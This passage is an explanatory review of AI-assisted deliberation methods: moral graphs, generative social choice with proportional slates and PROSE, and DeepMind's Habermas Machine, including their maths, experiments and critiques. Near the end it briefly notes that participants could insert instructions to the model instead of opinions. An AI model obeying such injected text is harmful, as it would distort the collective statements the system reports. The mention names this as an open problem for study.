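Moats and Ganguly also object that values may become less useful for guiding action as they become more universal. Republicans and Democrats might both agree that the wisdom of elders is important, but it is unclear what a chatbot should do about it. The cards partly answer this objection because their criteria can be fairly specific. One criterion from the trial is to help the person find people in their life with more experience.

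Another result from the trial strengthens the objection. Participants saw cards from all three scenarios and selected those they thought wise for their own scenario. They chose 38.2% of the cards written for their scenario and 38.3% of those written for the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. The similar rates could also mean that many cards are too general to distinguish advice about homework from advice about abortion. It is hard to tell which explanation is right, because the software chose which cards to show partly by popularity and similarity to the participant's own value.

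### Using the graph to train a model

The Institute calls the whole process, including model training, Democratic Fine-Tuning. A model would write several answers to a question. The system would identify the context, find the highest-ranked card for it, and have people or another language model score how well each answer follows the card. Training would then favour the highest-scoring answers. The context can change during a conversation, so a user who asks for advice and then starts to panic might need a different card.

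The 2024 paper demonstrates a simpler version without training. One of the researchers talked to GPT-4 about a child who refuses to take Ritalin, and GPT-4 selected cards from the graph as the conversation developed. This illustrates the idea but doesn't show that ordinary users would prefer the answers. The researchers wrote that they were training a model on a new, larger graph. On the funding page *Wise AI*, Klingefjord proposed to release an open model, a dataset and a paper within four to six months. In his closing note, he wrote that other sources had provided the funding, and he reported no model or results.

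The Meaning Alignment Institute has since taken up broader questions. In June 2025, its newsletter published an essay about an economic mechanism for human flourishing after artificial general intelligence arrives. Edelman discusses a later paper, *Full Stack Alignment*, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*. The paper is about aligning institutions as well as AI with "thick models of value".

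A commenter on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, the post that introduced the 2024 paper to the LessWrong forum, doubts that the format of the values explains the method's success. The commenter thinks the good answers come largely from the common sense the language model learned from human text. The format mainly determines how much people decide explicitly and how much they leave to the model. Researchers could test this by training one model on the moral graph and another on participants' first answers, then asking the participants which model better reflects what they meant.

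## Generative social choice: a set of statements in proportion to opinion

A moral graph doesn't show how many people hold each value. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023, since revised) makes proportion the main requirement. Its method turns people's free-text answers into a slate of k statements, each representing 1/k of the participants. If 60% of participants hold a view, three statements in a slate of five should express it. OpenAI's grant programme also supported this work.

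Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how voting rules turn individual preferences into a collective decision. It usually assumes that voters choose from a fixed list. Fish and colleagues give the example of the Brexit referendum, in which no intermediate option could win, however many people might have preferred one. Polis has a longer list, but its statements come from the participants, as *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) points out. A language model can write statements that nobody submitted and estimate how each person would rate them.

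Nobody can prove that a language model will do either job well, so Fish and colleagues first assume a model that answers two kinds of request perfectly, and prove what a procedure using it can guarantee. They then measure how close a real model comes to answering perfectly.

### Two requests to a language model

A *discriminative query* asks how well a statement represents a person. The answer is uᵢ(a), the rating person i would give statement a. The researchers used a scale from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

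A *generative query* asks for a new statement that suits part of a group. Given a set of people S and a number r, it returns

GEN(S, r) = the statement a with the highest possible r-th highest rating in S.

Suppose five residents would each rate "The city should do something about traffic" at 3, and would rate "The city should charge drivers, because the air is dirty" at 6, 6, 5, 1 and 0. With r = 5, the query compares the lowest ratings, 3 and 0, and selects the vague statement. With r = 3, it compares the third-highest ratings, 3 and 5, and selects the specific one. A large r therefore leads to a vague statement that nobody rates very low, and a small r to a statement that a few people like very much.

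### When a slate counts as proportional

*Justified representation* is an older standard from research on electing committees. With n people and k places, any n/k people who all approve of the same candidate are a large enough group to deserve a place. The standard requires that at least one member of every such group approves of a chosen candidate.

Suppose 12 residents need a slate of three statements about the road charge, so n/k is 4. Eight hold view X, that the city should introduce the charge, and four hold view Y, that it should not. The slate could be X, Y and Y′, where Y′ rewords Y. Everyone approves of at least one statement, so the slate meets the older standard, although two-thirds of the residents get only one of the three statements.

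Fish and colleagues add a matching between people and statements. A slate W satisfies *balanced justified representation* if there is a matching ω that gives each statement n/k people, rounded up or down, and there is no group S, statement a and rating θ for which

- |S| ≥ n/k,
- uᵢ(a) ≥ θ for everyone in S, and
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S.

Here |S| is the size of the group and ω(i) is the statement matched to person i. In words, if a group is large enough to deserve a statement, and all its members would rate some statement at θ or higher, then at least one of them must be matched to a statement they rate at θ or higher. The statement the group agrees on can be any possible statement, including one that nobody has written yet.

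The slate X, Y, Y′ fails this test. Each statement is assigned four people, so four of X's eight supporters have to be assigned to Y or Y′. Those four are enough to deserve a statement, and they all prefer X. The slate X, X′, Y passes because all 12 residents get a statement they agree with.

Balanced representation also favours specific statements over vague ones, which helps a slate keep *depth*. In another of the paper's examples, a slate of two statements must represent two people. Each person would give 3 to a statement about their own views, 0 to one about the other person's, and 2 to either of two vague statements. Some rival standards add up each person's ratings for the whole slate, so they favour the vague pair, which totals 4 per person rather than 3. Balanced representation counts only the statement matched to each person, and only the specific pair satisfies it.

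The protection is weaker than it may sound, because a group has no valid complaint if even one member has a good match. With 100 people and five statements, a like-minded group of exactly 20 could have one member with a good match and 19 with poor ones. In a like-minded group of 60, at most 19 could have poor matches, since any 20 poorly matched members would have a valid complaint.

Fish and colleagues considered a stricter rule that lets a group object whenever all its members would gain, even if they do not cross a common threshold. Sometimes no slate can satisfy this rule. In their example, three people's first and second choices form a cycle, so if the slate has only one of their statements, two of the three prefer the same alternative. With two such trios and a slate of three statements, one trio gets at most one statement, so two of its members can always object.

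### Building the slate one statement at a time

To build a slate, the procedure requests the statement whose n/k-th highest rating is as high as possible, adds it to the slate, and removes the n/k people who like it best. It then repeats these steps with the remaining people. For the 12 residents, it might run as follows.

| Round | Residents left | Statement added | Residents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
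| 1 | 8 for the charge, 4 against | X | 4 for |
| 2 | 4 for, 4 against | X′ | 4 for |
| 3 | 4 against | Y | 4 against |

In the first round, X and Y are tied because each has at least four people who fully agree with it. If the model returned Y first, the procedure would remove the four opponents, and the remaining rounds would produce X and X′. Either way, the slate has two statements for the charge and one against.

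If both queries are answered perfectly, this procedure always produces a slate with balanced justified representation. To see why, suppose at least n/k people would all rate some statement θ or higher. The procedure eventually removes everybody, so consider the round in which it removes the first member of this group. The whole group was still present when that round began, so the procedure could have chosen their statement, which would have scored at least θ with n/k people. The statement it chose scored at least as well, so the removed member rates it θ or higher, and the group has no valid complaint.

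### When the model can't read everyone's answers

To write the best statement for 10,000 people, GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in the study, would have to process everything they wrote, which is more text than it can handle at once. Fish and colleagues show that working in smaller batches can make proportional representation impossible.

Suppose a model must choose three statements (k) for nine people (n) but can read only two people's answers at a time. All nine would agree with one popular statement, but for every pair there is also a statement that only those two like. Both statements satisfy the pair, so the model may return the one that only they like. If it does this all three times, the statements satisfy at most six people. At least three people are left without a statement they agree with, although all nine would have accepted the popular one. The researchers prove that this can happen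 whenever the model reads answers from no more than (n/k) × (1 − 1/k) people at a time.

Batches of n/k people would be large enough if the model could try every possible batch. But there are more than 500 billion billion ways to choose 20 people out of 100. Even if the model can read an eighth of the population at a time, no procedure can guarantee proportional representation with fewer than

(2/k) × e^(n/12k)

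generative queries. For 96 people and four statements, this comes to about four, which is no obstacle. For 10,000 people, it is about 10⁹⁰.

These results depend on almost any set of people having a statement that appeals to them and nobody else. Real opinions have more structure. If people's views on a road charge run along a line from strongly for to strongly against, and everyone likes statements close to their own position, no statement will appeal to both ends but not to the middle.

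The *VC dimension*, a measure from learning theory, describes how much structure people's opinions have. It is the size of the largest group in which every possible subset has a statement that all its members, and nobody else in the group, rate above some threshold. When opinions lie along a line, the VC dimension is 2. For any two people, there are statements that appeal to both, to only one or the other, and to neither, but with three people, no statement can appeal to the outer two without also appealing to the one in the middle. If opinions vary along three dimensions, such as social, economic and religious views, the VC dimension is 4.

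If the VC dimension d is finite, random samples are enough. In each round, the model reads the answers of a new sample, leaving out anyone who already has a statement, and writes one for them. The procedure then uses predicted ratings to find the people in the whole population who like it best. The chance of an unproportional slate is at most δ if the sample size is a constant multiple of

k⁴ × (d + log(k/δ)).

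The number of participants doesn't appear in this formula, so in theory the method works as well for a country as for a town, but the sample can still be very large. For five statements, three dimensions of opinion and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the formula gives about 12,000 people, multiplied by a constant that the paper does not calculate. Doubling the number of statements increases the sample at least 16-fold. An organiser can't use the theorem to decide how many answers to give GPT-4o.

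### Predicting ratings and finding groups

To test a real model, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion. Participants answered four open questions and summarised their position in three sentences. They also rated five example statements that GPT-4o had written without seeing anyone's answers, and explained each rating. The median participant took 26 minutes.

For the discriminative query, GPT-4o read one person's answers and their ratings of four example statements, then predicted their rating of the fifth. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. The procedure depends more on the order of the ratings than on their exact values, so the researchers also compared pairs of predictions. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

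The more relevant figure is the accuracy in comparing two people's ratings of the same statement, because the procedure has to decide who likes a given statement best. That accuracy is 83.3%, so about one comparison in six is wrong. In the DeliberationBank study, general-purpose models did much worse at predicting people's ratings of summaries, but they were given only one short opinion. The abortion statements also took clearly different positions, which probably made them easier to order. Fish and colleagues say that researchers still need to study bias against particular groups and viewpoints, which average accuracy can hide.

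The generative query was harder. When GPT-4o had to find a group of people who could agree and then write a statement for them, it wrote well but chose the groups badly. The researchers therefore gave the choice of groups to a clustering program:

1. GPT-4o summarises each person's answers as lists of their main points, specific details and relevant background, plus a short overview.
2. The researchers pick 50 of these points at random, and GPT-4o rates how far each person agrees with each point. The 50 ratings give everyone a position in a 50-dimensional space.
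3. The program forms several groups of people who are close together, using a version of k-means that keeps groups equal in size, as well as smaller groups of neighbours.
4. GPT-4o writes a statement for each group, aiming to satisfy its least satisfied member.
5. The discriminative query predicts everyone's ratings, and the best statement goes on the slate.

In a separate test of the writing step, Fish and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of four participants and had GPT-4o write a statement for each group. They compared it with the four members' own statements, scoring each statement by the lowest rating GPT-4o predicted any member would give it. The model's statement beat all four in 61.1% of groups, compared with the 20% expected if its statements were no better than people's. The best of four attempts by the model beat all four in 79.0%. Because the ratings were predictions, the test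 doesn't show that the participants would have preferred the model's statements.

### The abortion survey

The researchers used the 100 sets of answers from August 2024 to produce a slate of five statements. A new sample of 100 US residents then rated these statements and five others that GPT-4o had written from a single prompt containing all the original answers. Both samples matched the population on gender and 2020 presidential vote but were younger.

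For each slate, Fish and colleagues matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible, then looked at how people had rated the statement they were matched to.

| Result | Full procedure | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| "Exceptionally" represented | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" represented | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |

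Of the 100 people, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. This is a strong result, especially as the raters had not supplied the original opinions. But the slate from the single request represented 78 people that well, and the paper reports no test of whether the difference could be due to chance. Most of the success may come from GPT-4o's ability to describe familiar American positions on abortion. The matching also used people's actual ratings, so the figures show how well each slate can do under the most favourable assignment.

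The full procedure has a clearer advantage on proportion. Fish and colleagues looked for groups of people who would all have rated a statement on the other slate highly but had rated their own statement lower. The largest such group had five people for the full procedure and nine for the single request. Both are smaller than the 20 people needed for a violation, but a statement on neither slate might have united a larger group.

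Representing opinions in proportion makes the slate repetitive. Three of its five statements make almost the same point, that abortion should be legal and that the decision belongs to the woman. Another says it should be illegal in most cases. The last opposes abortion as a form of birth control, accepts it in cases such as rape or danger to the mother's life, and calls for better education. The share of pro-choice statements fits the original sample, in which about 60 people preferred one of the two pro-choice examples.

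However, about eight of the original 100 people preferred a different example, which would allow abortion in the first trimester and restrict it afterwards. No statement on the full procedure's slate represents them. The single request produced one statement that supports a time limit and another that would ban abortion in all cases. Its slate covered a wider range of views but reflected their proportions less well than the full procedure's did.

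An official would probably learn more from one pro-choice statement labelled "about 60%" than from three similar paragraphs. The other two places could then go to one statement supporting a time limit and one supporting a complete ban. This arrangement, which also seemed best for the road charge, would need a different rule from balanced representation and a reliable count of how many people hold each view.

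### A word budget instead of a fixed number

In a sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) let the organiser set a total length instead of a number of statements. Every participant controls an equal share of the words. If 100 residents share a 200-word slate, each has two words, so the 15 who are worried about disabled drivers can claim a statement of 30 words. A group needs at least

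c × n / B

members, rounded up, to claim a statement of c words, where B is the budget. A small group can therefore get a short statement where a fixed slate of five would give it no claim at all.

The balanced matching still applies. In the paper's example, nine people hold one opinion, one person holds the opposite, and the budget is 100 words. Two statements of ten words each would make the split look even, so the rule requires 90 words for the majority opinion and ten for the minority opinion. As in any strictly proportional summary, the majority opinion gets 90 words even if ten would be enough to express it.

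The procedure starts with a high standard of agreement and generates statements of various lengths. If the people who agree with a statement that strongly have large enough combined word allowances to cover its length, the procedure adds it to the slate and removes those people. When no statement qualifies, it lowers the standard. It continues until everyone has a statement, so the organiser doesn't have to decide how many there should be.

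Boehmer and colleagues also work out how the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. They allow predicted ratings to be wrong by up to β points. A generated statement may also lose δ points of agreement and attract only a fraction γ of the support the best one would, and the model may search only among statements that use a fraction μ of the permitted words. A group's complaint then counts only if the group is 1/(γμ) times the usual size and its members rate their own statements more than 2β + δ points below θ. The prediction error counts twice because the model may underestimate how much people like the better statement and overestimate how much they like their own.

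For example, if predictions can be wrong by one point and generated statements attract at least 80% of the best possible support, with no other errors, a group must be 1.25 times the usual size and more than two points short. The researchers prove that no procedure can improve on 2β + δ. But β is the largest prediction error for any person and any statement, and the tests of GPT-4o measured only average errors. If even one prediction could be wrong by three points on the sequel's six-point scale, the guarantee would rule nothing out, because nobody can be more than six points short.

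### How the sequel did in tests

Boehmer and colleagues built PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), a program that needs only a piece of text from each person. They tried it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 people from an earlier Polis conversation in Bowling Green. Each person's share of the slate was two words for the drug reviews and four for Bowling Green.

GPT-4o scored each slate, using a different and more elaborate prompt than the one inside PROSE. Nobody asked these people what they thought of the results. A score of 3 means that a statement captures a majority of a person's views and reasons, with some omissions or contradictions, and a score of 4 means that it captures about two-thirds of them. The table shows the average scores.

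| Method | Birth control, evenly mixed ratings | Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | Weight-loss drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 |
| PROSE with fixed shares and no word limit | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| Clustering, then one statement per group | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| Single request with the comments | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| Single request without the comments | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

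PROSE had the highest average every time. The paper calls its improvements statistically significant, but two of the differences for the weight-loss drug are not (p = 0.224 and p = 0.053). On the same reviews, GPT-4o scored higher when it had not read any of them, which is a reason to be cautious about the scores.

The researchers also tested proportionality by checking, for each of 100 statements that PROSE had generated, whether a large enough group would prefer it to the statements assigned to them from the slate. Such a group, which violates proportionality, existed for 5% to 19% of the statements with PROSE's slates, compared with 13% to 68% with the other methods' slates. By GPT-4o's scores, none of the four PROSE slates fully met the standard that the theory guarantees when queries are answered perfectly.

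Boehmer and colleagues also tested predictions against real votes from the full Polis conversation. They took 51 people who had agreed with at least five of other participants' comments and disagreed with at least five. GPT-4o used each person's own comments to predict how much they would approve of ten of the comments they had voted on. For 84% of people, the average prediction was higher for the comments they had agreed with than for those they had disagreed with. This suggests that short comments contain useful information, but an average over five comments is easier to predict than a single vote.

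The Bowling Green slate has 19 statements, six of them about traffic. One reads "Fund arts education now" and another says the city needs more resources for pets but doesn't specify them. According to Boehmer and colleagues, this fragmentation arises because the process starts with a high standard of agreement and then lowers it. A detailed statement may narrowly miss the support it needs at the high standard, so the process first selects a short one that satisfies a few people, then removes those people from later rounds. When the standard drops, the detailed statement no longer has enough supporters.

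Fixing the number of statements at five caused the opposite problem. One statement combined complaints about internet prices, bullying in schools, sex education and a missing bypass. The original theory assumes that a statement expresses a person's entire viewpoint. This works for a question such as whether abortion should be legal, but when the question is what should change in a city, people who agree about the bypass may disagree about sex education. Running the method separately for each topic would probably produce a more useful report.

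### What the slates leave out

With a fixed number of statements, a group of fewer than n/k people has no claim to one of its own. If the 100 residents in the road charge example get five statements, it takes 20 people to claim one. Two statements could go to the 40 who want cleaner air, one to the 20 who want lower bus fares and one to 20 of the 25 who object to the cost. The last would have to suit both the other five who object to the cost and the 15 who are worried about disabled drivers. "I oppose the charge" might satisfy both groups, but then the slate would not mention disabled drivers. The 15 would have a claim to their own statement only if there were at least seven statements.

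Another reason differences within a group disappear is that Fish and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to leave out anything on which the group's members fundamentally disagree, unless it can find wording they would all accept. If the clustering program puts unconditional supporters of the charge together with people who want lower bus fares first, the statement may leave out fares. The statement must also read like one person's opinion and not mention that views differ, so readers can't tell from it that the group was divided.

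The original method loses some detail even earlier, because GPT-4o writes the slate from summaries of people's answers. Fish and colleagues kept the summaries even after newer models could read all 100 answers at once, partly because summarizing may reduce bias from people's writing styles. The discriminative query still uses the full answers, so it can reject a statement that doesn't fit them, but it can't restore an experience that the summary left out. PROSE instead passes people's own text to the model that writes the statements.

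Neither version measures *intensity*. *Traceability* would be easier to add, because the procedure already matches each person to a statement. An organiser could publish people's original answers under their matched statement, which would also let readers see the disagreements that the statement omits.

Later research applies similar ideas to other problems. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) and *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) look for one agreed text, as the Habermas Machine does. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) is about representing the viewpoints of simulated people.

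Neither Fish and colleagues nor Boehmer and colleagues report that a government or other organisation has used their method for a real decision. Boehmer and colleagues call the original implementation "largely a proof of concept" and say that their own work should at most inform decisions. One unsolved problem is that a participant could try to influence the slate by writing instructions to the model instead of an opinion.

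For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend letting participants vote on the slate alongside statements written by participants. The organisers would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement revealed a group of at least n/k people with a valid complaint. Otherwise they could run the procedure again or choose a proportional slate from the statements people had voted on. The vote would also show whether people recognise their own views in the slate. The abortion study could not show this because the 100 people who supplied the opinions never saw the five statements.

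## The Habermas Machine: one group statement that includes dissent

A slate gives each sufficiently large group its own statement. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, looks for one statement that a whole group will accept, and members criticise it before they choose a final version. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and published the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, October 2024). The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who emphasised communication as the way to reach mutual understanding.

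### From separate opinions to one text

Groups usually had five members. Each group spent about 15 minutes on a yes-or-no question about British politics, such as whether voting should be compulsory.

1. Each member rates their agreement with a position on the question and writes a short paragraph explaining their view.
2. A language model reads all the paragraphs and drafts a number of group statements, for example 32.
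3. A second model, called a reward model, takes one member's paragraph at a time and predicts how that member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to find the most promising drafts.
5. The members rank a few drafts themselves, and the same rule picks the winner.
6. Each member writes a criticism of the winner. The language model uses the criticisms, the original opinions and the winner to write new drafts, and the group repeats steps 3 to 5.
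7. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one, then rate their agreement with the position again.

The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 saves members from reading dozens of drafts, but a wrong prediction can eliminate a good draft before anyone sees it. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that the reward model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to explain their views. They suggest showing members the predictions so that members can correct them.

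Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model. The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that people had rated highly, and the reward model on people's rankings. The reward model has 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is tiny by current standards. It still predicted rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model with no special training for the task, according to *habermas machine*, a LessWrong forum explainer that draws on the paper's supplement. Gemini 1.5 Pro is out of date, so a current model might do better.

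### How the Schulze rule picks a winner

All the votes in the study, both simulated and real, use the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. Suppose five residents rank three drafts about the road charge:

- A: The city should introduce the charge without exemptions.
- B: The city should introduce the charge but exempt disabled drivers.
- C: The city should not introduce the charge.

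| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| One | B | A | C |
| Two | C | B | A |

A and C lead on first choices, with two each. If the group eliminates B and holds a run-off, the member who wanted B switches to A, which wins 3–2. The Schulze method gives a different result because it looks at every pair:

| Pair | Winner |
|---|---|
| A and B | B, 3–2 |
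| B and C | B, 3–2 |
| A and C | A, 3–2 |

B beats both of the others, so it wins, although only one member put it first. Nobody put it last.

Sometimes every statement loses to another one. Suppose that in a group of seven, three people rank the drafts A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B 5–2, B beats C 5–2, and C beats A 4–3. The Schulze method resolves this by following chains of victories. A chain is only as strong as its weakest link, so

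strength of X over Y = the highest value, among all chains from X to Y, of the lowest winning vote in the chain.

A beats B with five votes and B beats C with five, so A's strength over C is 5. C's strength over A is only 4, from its direct win. A's strength over B is also 5, and B's strength over A is only 4, through C, so A wins. In a group of five with three statements, a cycle like this always leaves at least two statements tied, so the group also needs a way to break ties.

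The explainer gives two reasons for choosing this method: it is hard to manipulate, and near-copies of a statement don't affect the result. The second reason matters because a language model may express the same idea in several drafts. If three residents support a charge and two oppose it, but the supporters split their first choices among three versions of "introduce the charge", the opponents' statement wins a count of first choices with two votes to each version's one. Under the Schulze method, each version beats the opponents' statement 3–2 head-to-head, so one of them wins.

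However, the method doesn't always favour a compromise. If three residents rank the drafts A, B, C and the other two rank them C, B, A, then A beats each of the others 3–2. B loses even if everyone could accept it and the two who ranked A last find A intolerable, because rankings record the order of people's preferences but not how strong they are.

### The 2022 forerunner

An earlier version of the system did try to take those distances into account. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, had the reward model predict a score for each member's agreement with each draft. They combined the scores with a formula from welfare economics:

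W = [(1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1 − α)]^(1/(1 − α)).

Here n is the number of members, uᵢ is the predicted agreement of member i, and α controls how much the least satisfied members count. When α is 0, W is the average score. As α increases, W approaches the lowest score. (When α is exactly 1, the formula doesn't work and the geometric mean takes its place.)

Suppose five members would score statement A at 7, 7, 7, 2 and 2, and statement B at 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4. A has the higher average, 5 compared with 4.6, but B has the higher minimum, 4 compared with 2, so the choice of α determines which one wins. In practice, Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference in people's ratings when they changed the formula. The later system uses rankings instead of scores because, as Tessler and colleagues explain in the 2026 paper, one person's score may not mean the same as another's, and scores might reward members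 who exaggerate their likes or dislikes.

The 2022 study recruited 3,211 people in 746 groups for training and testing. About half of the test questions divided the group, in that at least one member disagreed with the rest about the original position. On those questions, 65.6% of the system's statements were less divisive than the original position. In 40.8% of cases, the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

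Participants also compared the system's statements with the opinions of other members of their group, and preferred their favourite statement to their favourite opinion 65% of the time. But members had written those opinions to express their own views, not to find agreement, so the comparison favoured the system.

A better test checked whether the system used people's opinions or just wrote sensible text that anyone would like. For some statements, the researchers secretly left out the opinions of one or two of the five members. Those members rated their agreement 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale than members whose opinions were included, but rated the statement's quality about the same. The statements therefore did depend on the particular opinions, but half a point is a small drop when someone's opinion has been ignored completely. An organiser who looked only at approval ratings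 could easily miss the omission.

### The experiments of 2024

In the main comparison, some participants acted as mediators and wrote group statements from the members' opinions. Tessler and colleagues found that people preferred the machine's statements to the human mediators' and rated them as more informative, clearer and less biased. The machine also produced its statements in seconds, compared with several minutes for the human mediators.

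According to the explainer, the machine had a slight advantage over the human mediators, who were untrained and came from the same pool as the other participants. If so, the result doesn't show that the machine can outperform a professional mediator. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues put less emphasis on beating human mediators than on the chance to make deliberation quick, fair and possible for larger groups.

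Members preferred the statements revised after the round of criticism, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort people had put into them. The researchers also removed parts of the system in turn and found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval.

Groups were less divided after the process. According to the explainer, agreement increased by about the same amount with human mediators, so the change does not depend on using AI. Agreement did not increase in a comparison group that saw other people's opinions without any mediation. The increase therefore seems to come from having a shared text to criticise and revise, not just from reading opinions. The researchers did not compare the machine with a live conversation, so the study can't show whether talking would have worked better.

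The changes of opinion were also modest. When asked about polarised subjects such as Brexit at a public talk in 2025, Tessler said that the shifts were small but significant and that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected (The GovLab, *The Peacemaking Machine*, 2025).

The researchers then repeated the process as a virtual citizens' assembly with a sample that matched the UK population demographically. The Sortition Foundation, which promotes selecting citizens by lot, helped to recruit the participants. The main findings held, and on some topics the views of separate groups moved in the same direction. This is evidence that the groups were not merely following the wording of their own statements, which might have moved them in different directions. The matched sample also reduces a worry about the training data, which came from 2,110 people on a recruitment website and included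 too few people over 65.

### How much weight the minority gets

Tessler and colleagues wanted to know whether the winning statements reflected the minority's opinions or only the majority's. They first divided each group according to whether members had agreed or disagreed with the original position. They then used a text embedding, which turns a piece of writing into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Chooi and colleagues describe the next step as a regression that predicts the winning statement's numbers from a mixture of the members' opinions. In simplified form,

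g ≈ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where g is the embedding of the winning statement, xᵢ is the embedding of member i's opinion, and wᵢ is the weight that gives the closest match.

For example, suppose four residents support the road charge and one opposes it. If all five weights are 0.2, the opponent has 20% of the influence on the statement, in proportion to the size of the minority. If the opponent's weight is 0.3 and the supporters share the remaining 0.7, the minority has more influence than its size would give it.

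In the experiments, the first statements gave the majority and the minority weight in proportion to their numbers. The statements revised after criticism gave the minority more than its share. A likely reason is that people who already like a statement have little to correct, while those who dislike it can say exactly what is missing.

This is the best evidence in favour of a single text, but it is an average across groups. Chooi and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee influence for the minority in any particular group. If the minority had twice its share of influence in half of the groups and none in the other half, the average would still be proportional. The GovLab's claim that the system ensures all viewpoints enter the final statement is therefore too strong.

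An embedding also measures resemblance rather than agreement. "We considered the needs of disabled drivers but support the charge without exemptions" would resemble the opponent's comment because it mentions the same people, although it rejects what she wants. The Polis researchers found that a standard embedding barely distinguished a statement from its negation. Tessler and colleagues partly addressed this by finding the direction in the embeddings that separates "yes" from "no" on each question. The group statements usually fell between the members' opinions along that direction, which suggests they were compromises.

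Even so, a line from "yes" to "no" doesn't capture people's reasons, so a statement could give opponents of the road charge their full weight by discussing only the cost. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect because common ground often involves a new idea unlike any of the original opinions.

In one session about compulsory voting, according to the explainer, the winning statement mainly opposed the policy and proposed that the government encourage people to vote without coercion. None of the five participants had suggested that proposal. It may have been a helpful compromise, but a reader would wrongly assume that it came from the group. Marking proposals that the system added would improve *traceability*.

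### Later tests with the same data or other models

DeepMind published the questions and the data, and other researchers have used them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* creates 6,020 variants from 301 of the questions and the opinions people wrote, to test how robust language models are. It leaves out the voting and the criticisms, so it doesn't replicate the original experiment.

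*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* reports a test of the Habermas method with a small Google model, Gemma 2 9B. The test used a language model, not human judges, to measure how well each statement fitted the members' opinions, with an emphasis on the member it fitted worst. The Habermas method scored 15.54 with one draft and 15.55 with 50 (lower is better), with no clear improvement in between. A simpler method that generates several drafts and picks the best did better at every number of drafts.

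This result may not contradict DeepMind's finding that the simulated election contributes most to people's approval, because the two tests measured different things. A simulated election can only be as good as its predictions of people's preferences. The result is a reason to be careful with simpler imitations of the Habermas Machine that replace the specially trained reward model with an ordinary language model, but it doesn't show that the original failed with people.

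### Members who never talk to each other

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the process has little to do with deliberation. Participants write twice and evaluate statements twice, always alone. They can't question each other's reasons or defend their own. When someone changes her mind, she is responding to a text that a machine chose because it predicted she would like it, not to another person's argument. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation.

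Tessler has accepted part of this criticism. At the 2025 talk, he called the approach "minimally deliberative" and acknowledged that it loses emotional cues and personal bonds. The 2026 paper defends keeping members apart as a form of caucus mediation, in which a mediator deals with each side privately. People may be more honest if nobody else in the group knows which opinion is theirs. In surveys after the experiments, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to change their position.

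Those answers show that people found the process useful, but not that they understood each other. Someone can approve of a statement without being able to explain why another member objected to the first draft. Researchers could test understanding by asking each member to describe an opposing view, then asking the person who holds it whether the description is fair. If members did badly, the organiser could show them the original opinions or let them talk before the final vote. The 2026 paper also suggests that a human mediator could have the machine write drafts, then edit them before showing them to the group.

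Palomo Hernández also objects to treating agreement as the purpose of deliberation. He argues that DeepMind misread Habermas, who held that people must be open to agreement but may finish without reaching it. A process that always ends with a group statement leaves no way to report that the members' positions are irreconcilable. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, likewise questions what kind of agreement such a machine produces and whether that agreement is morally inclusive.

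*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that different instructions could make the Habermas Machine highlight areas of disagreement. Tessler and colleagues suggest statements of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which could set the agenda for another discussion. But DeepMind trained the reward model on people's preferences among statements of common ground, so the researchers would need to check that it doesn't give a low score to an honest account of a disagreement because fewer people like it.

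Two of Palomo Hernández's other criticisms are weaker. He says the designers define fairness as maximising the group's total satisfaction, but that describes the 2022 system better than the later one, which uses ranked votes. He also objects that an AI model and the researchers set the agenda. The model generated the questions, and DeepMind removed those it thought likely to provoke extremist or offensive comments. But as he acknowledges, a city could use the same system with questions that residents chose.

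### Vague wording and hidden dissent

A system designed to win approval may do so by producing vague statements. *Agora* (2026), a paper about a tool for practising consensus-finding, gives the example "the wage should be fair". Nearly everyone can agree with this because it leaves each person free to decide what is fair. The paper's scoring guide therefore rates a proposal's quality separately from its support.

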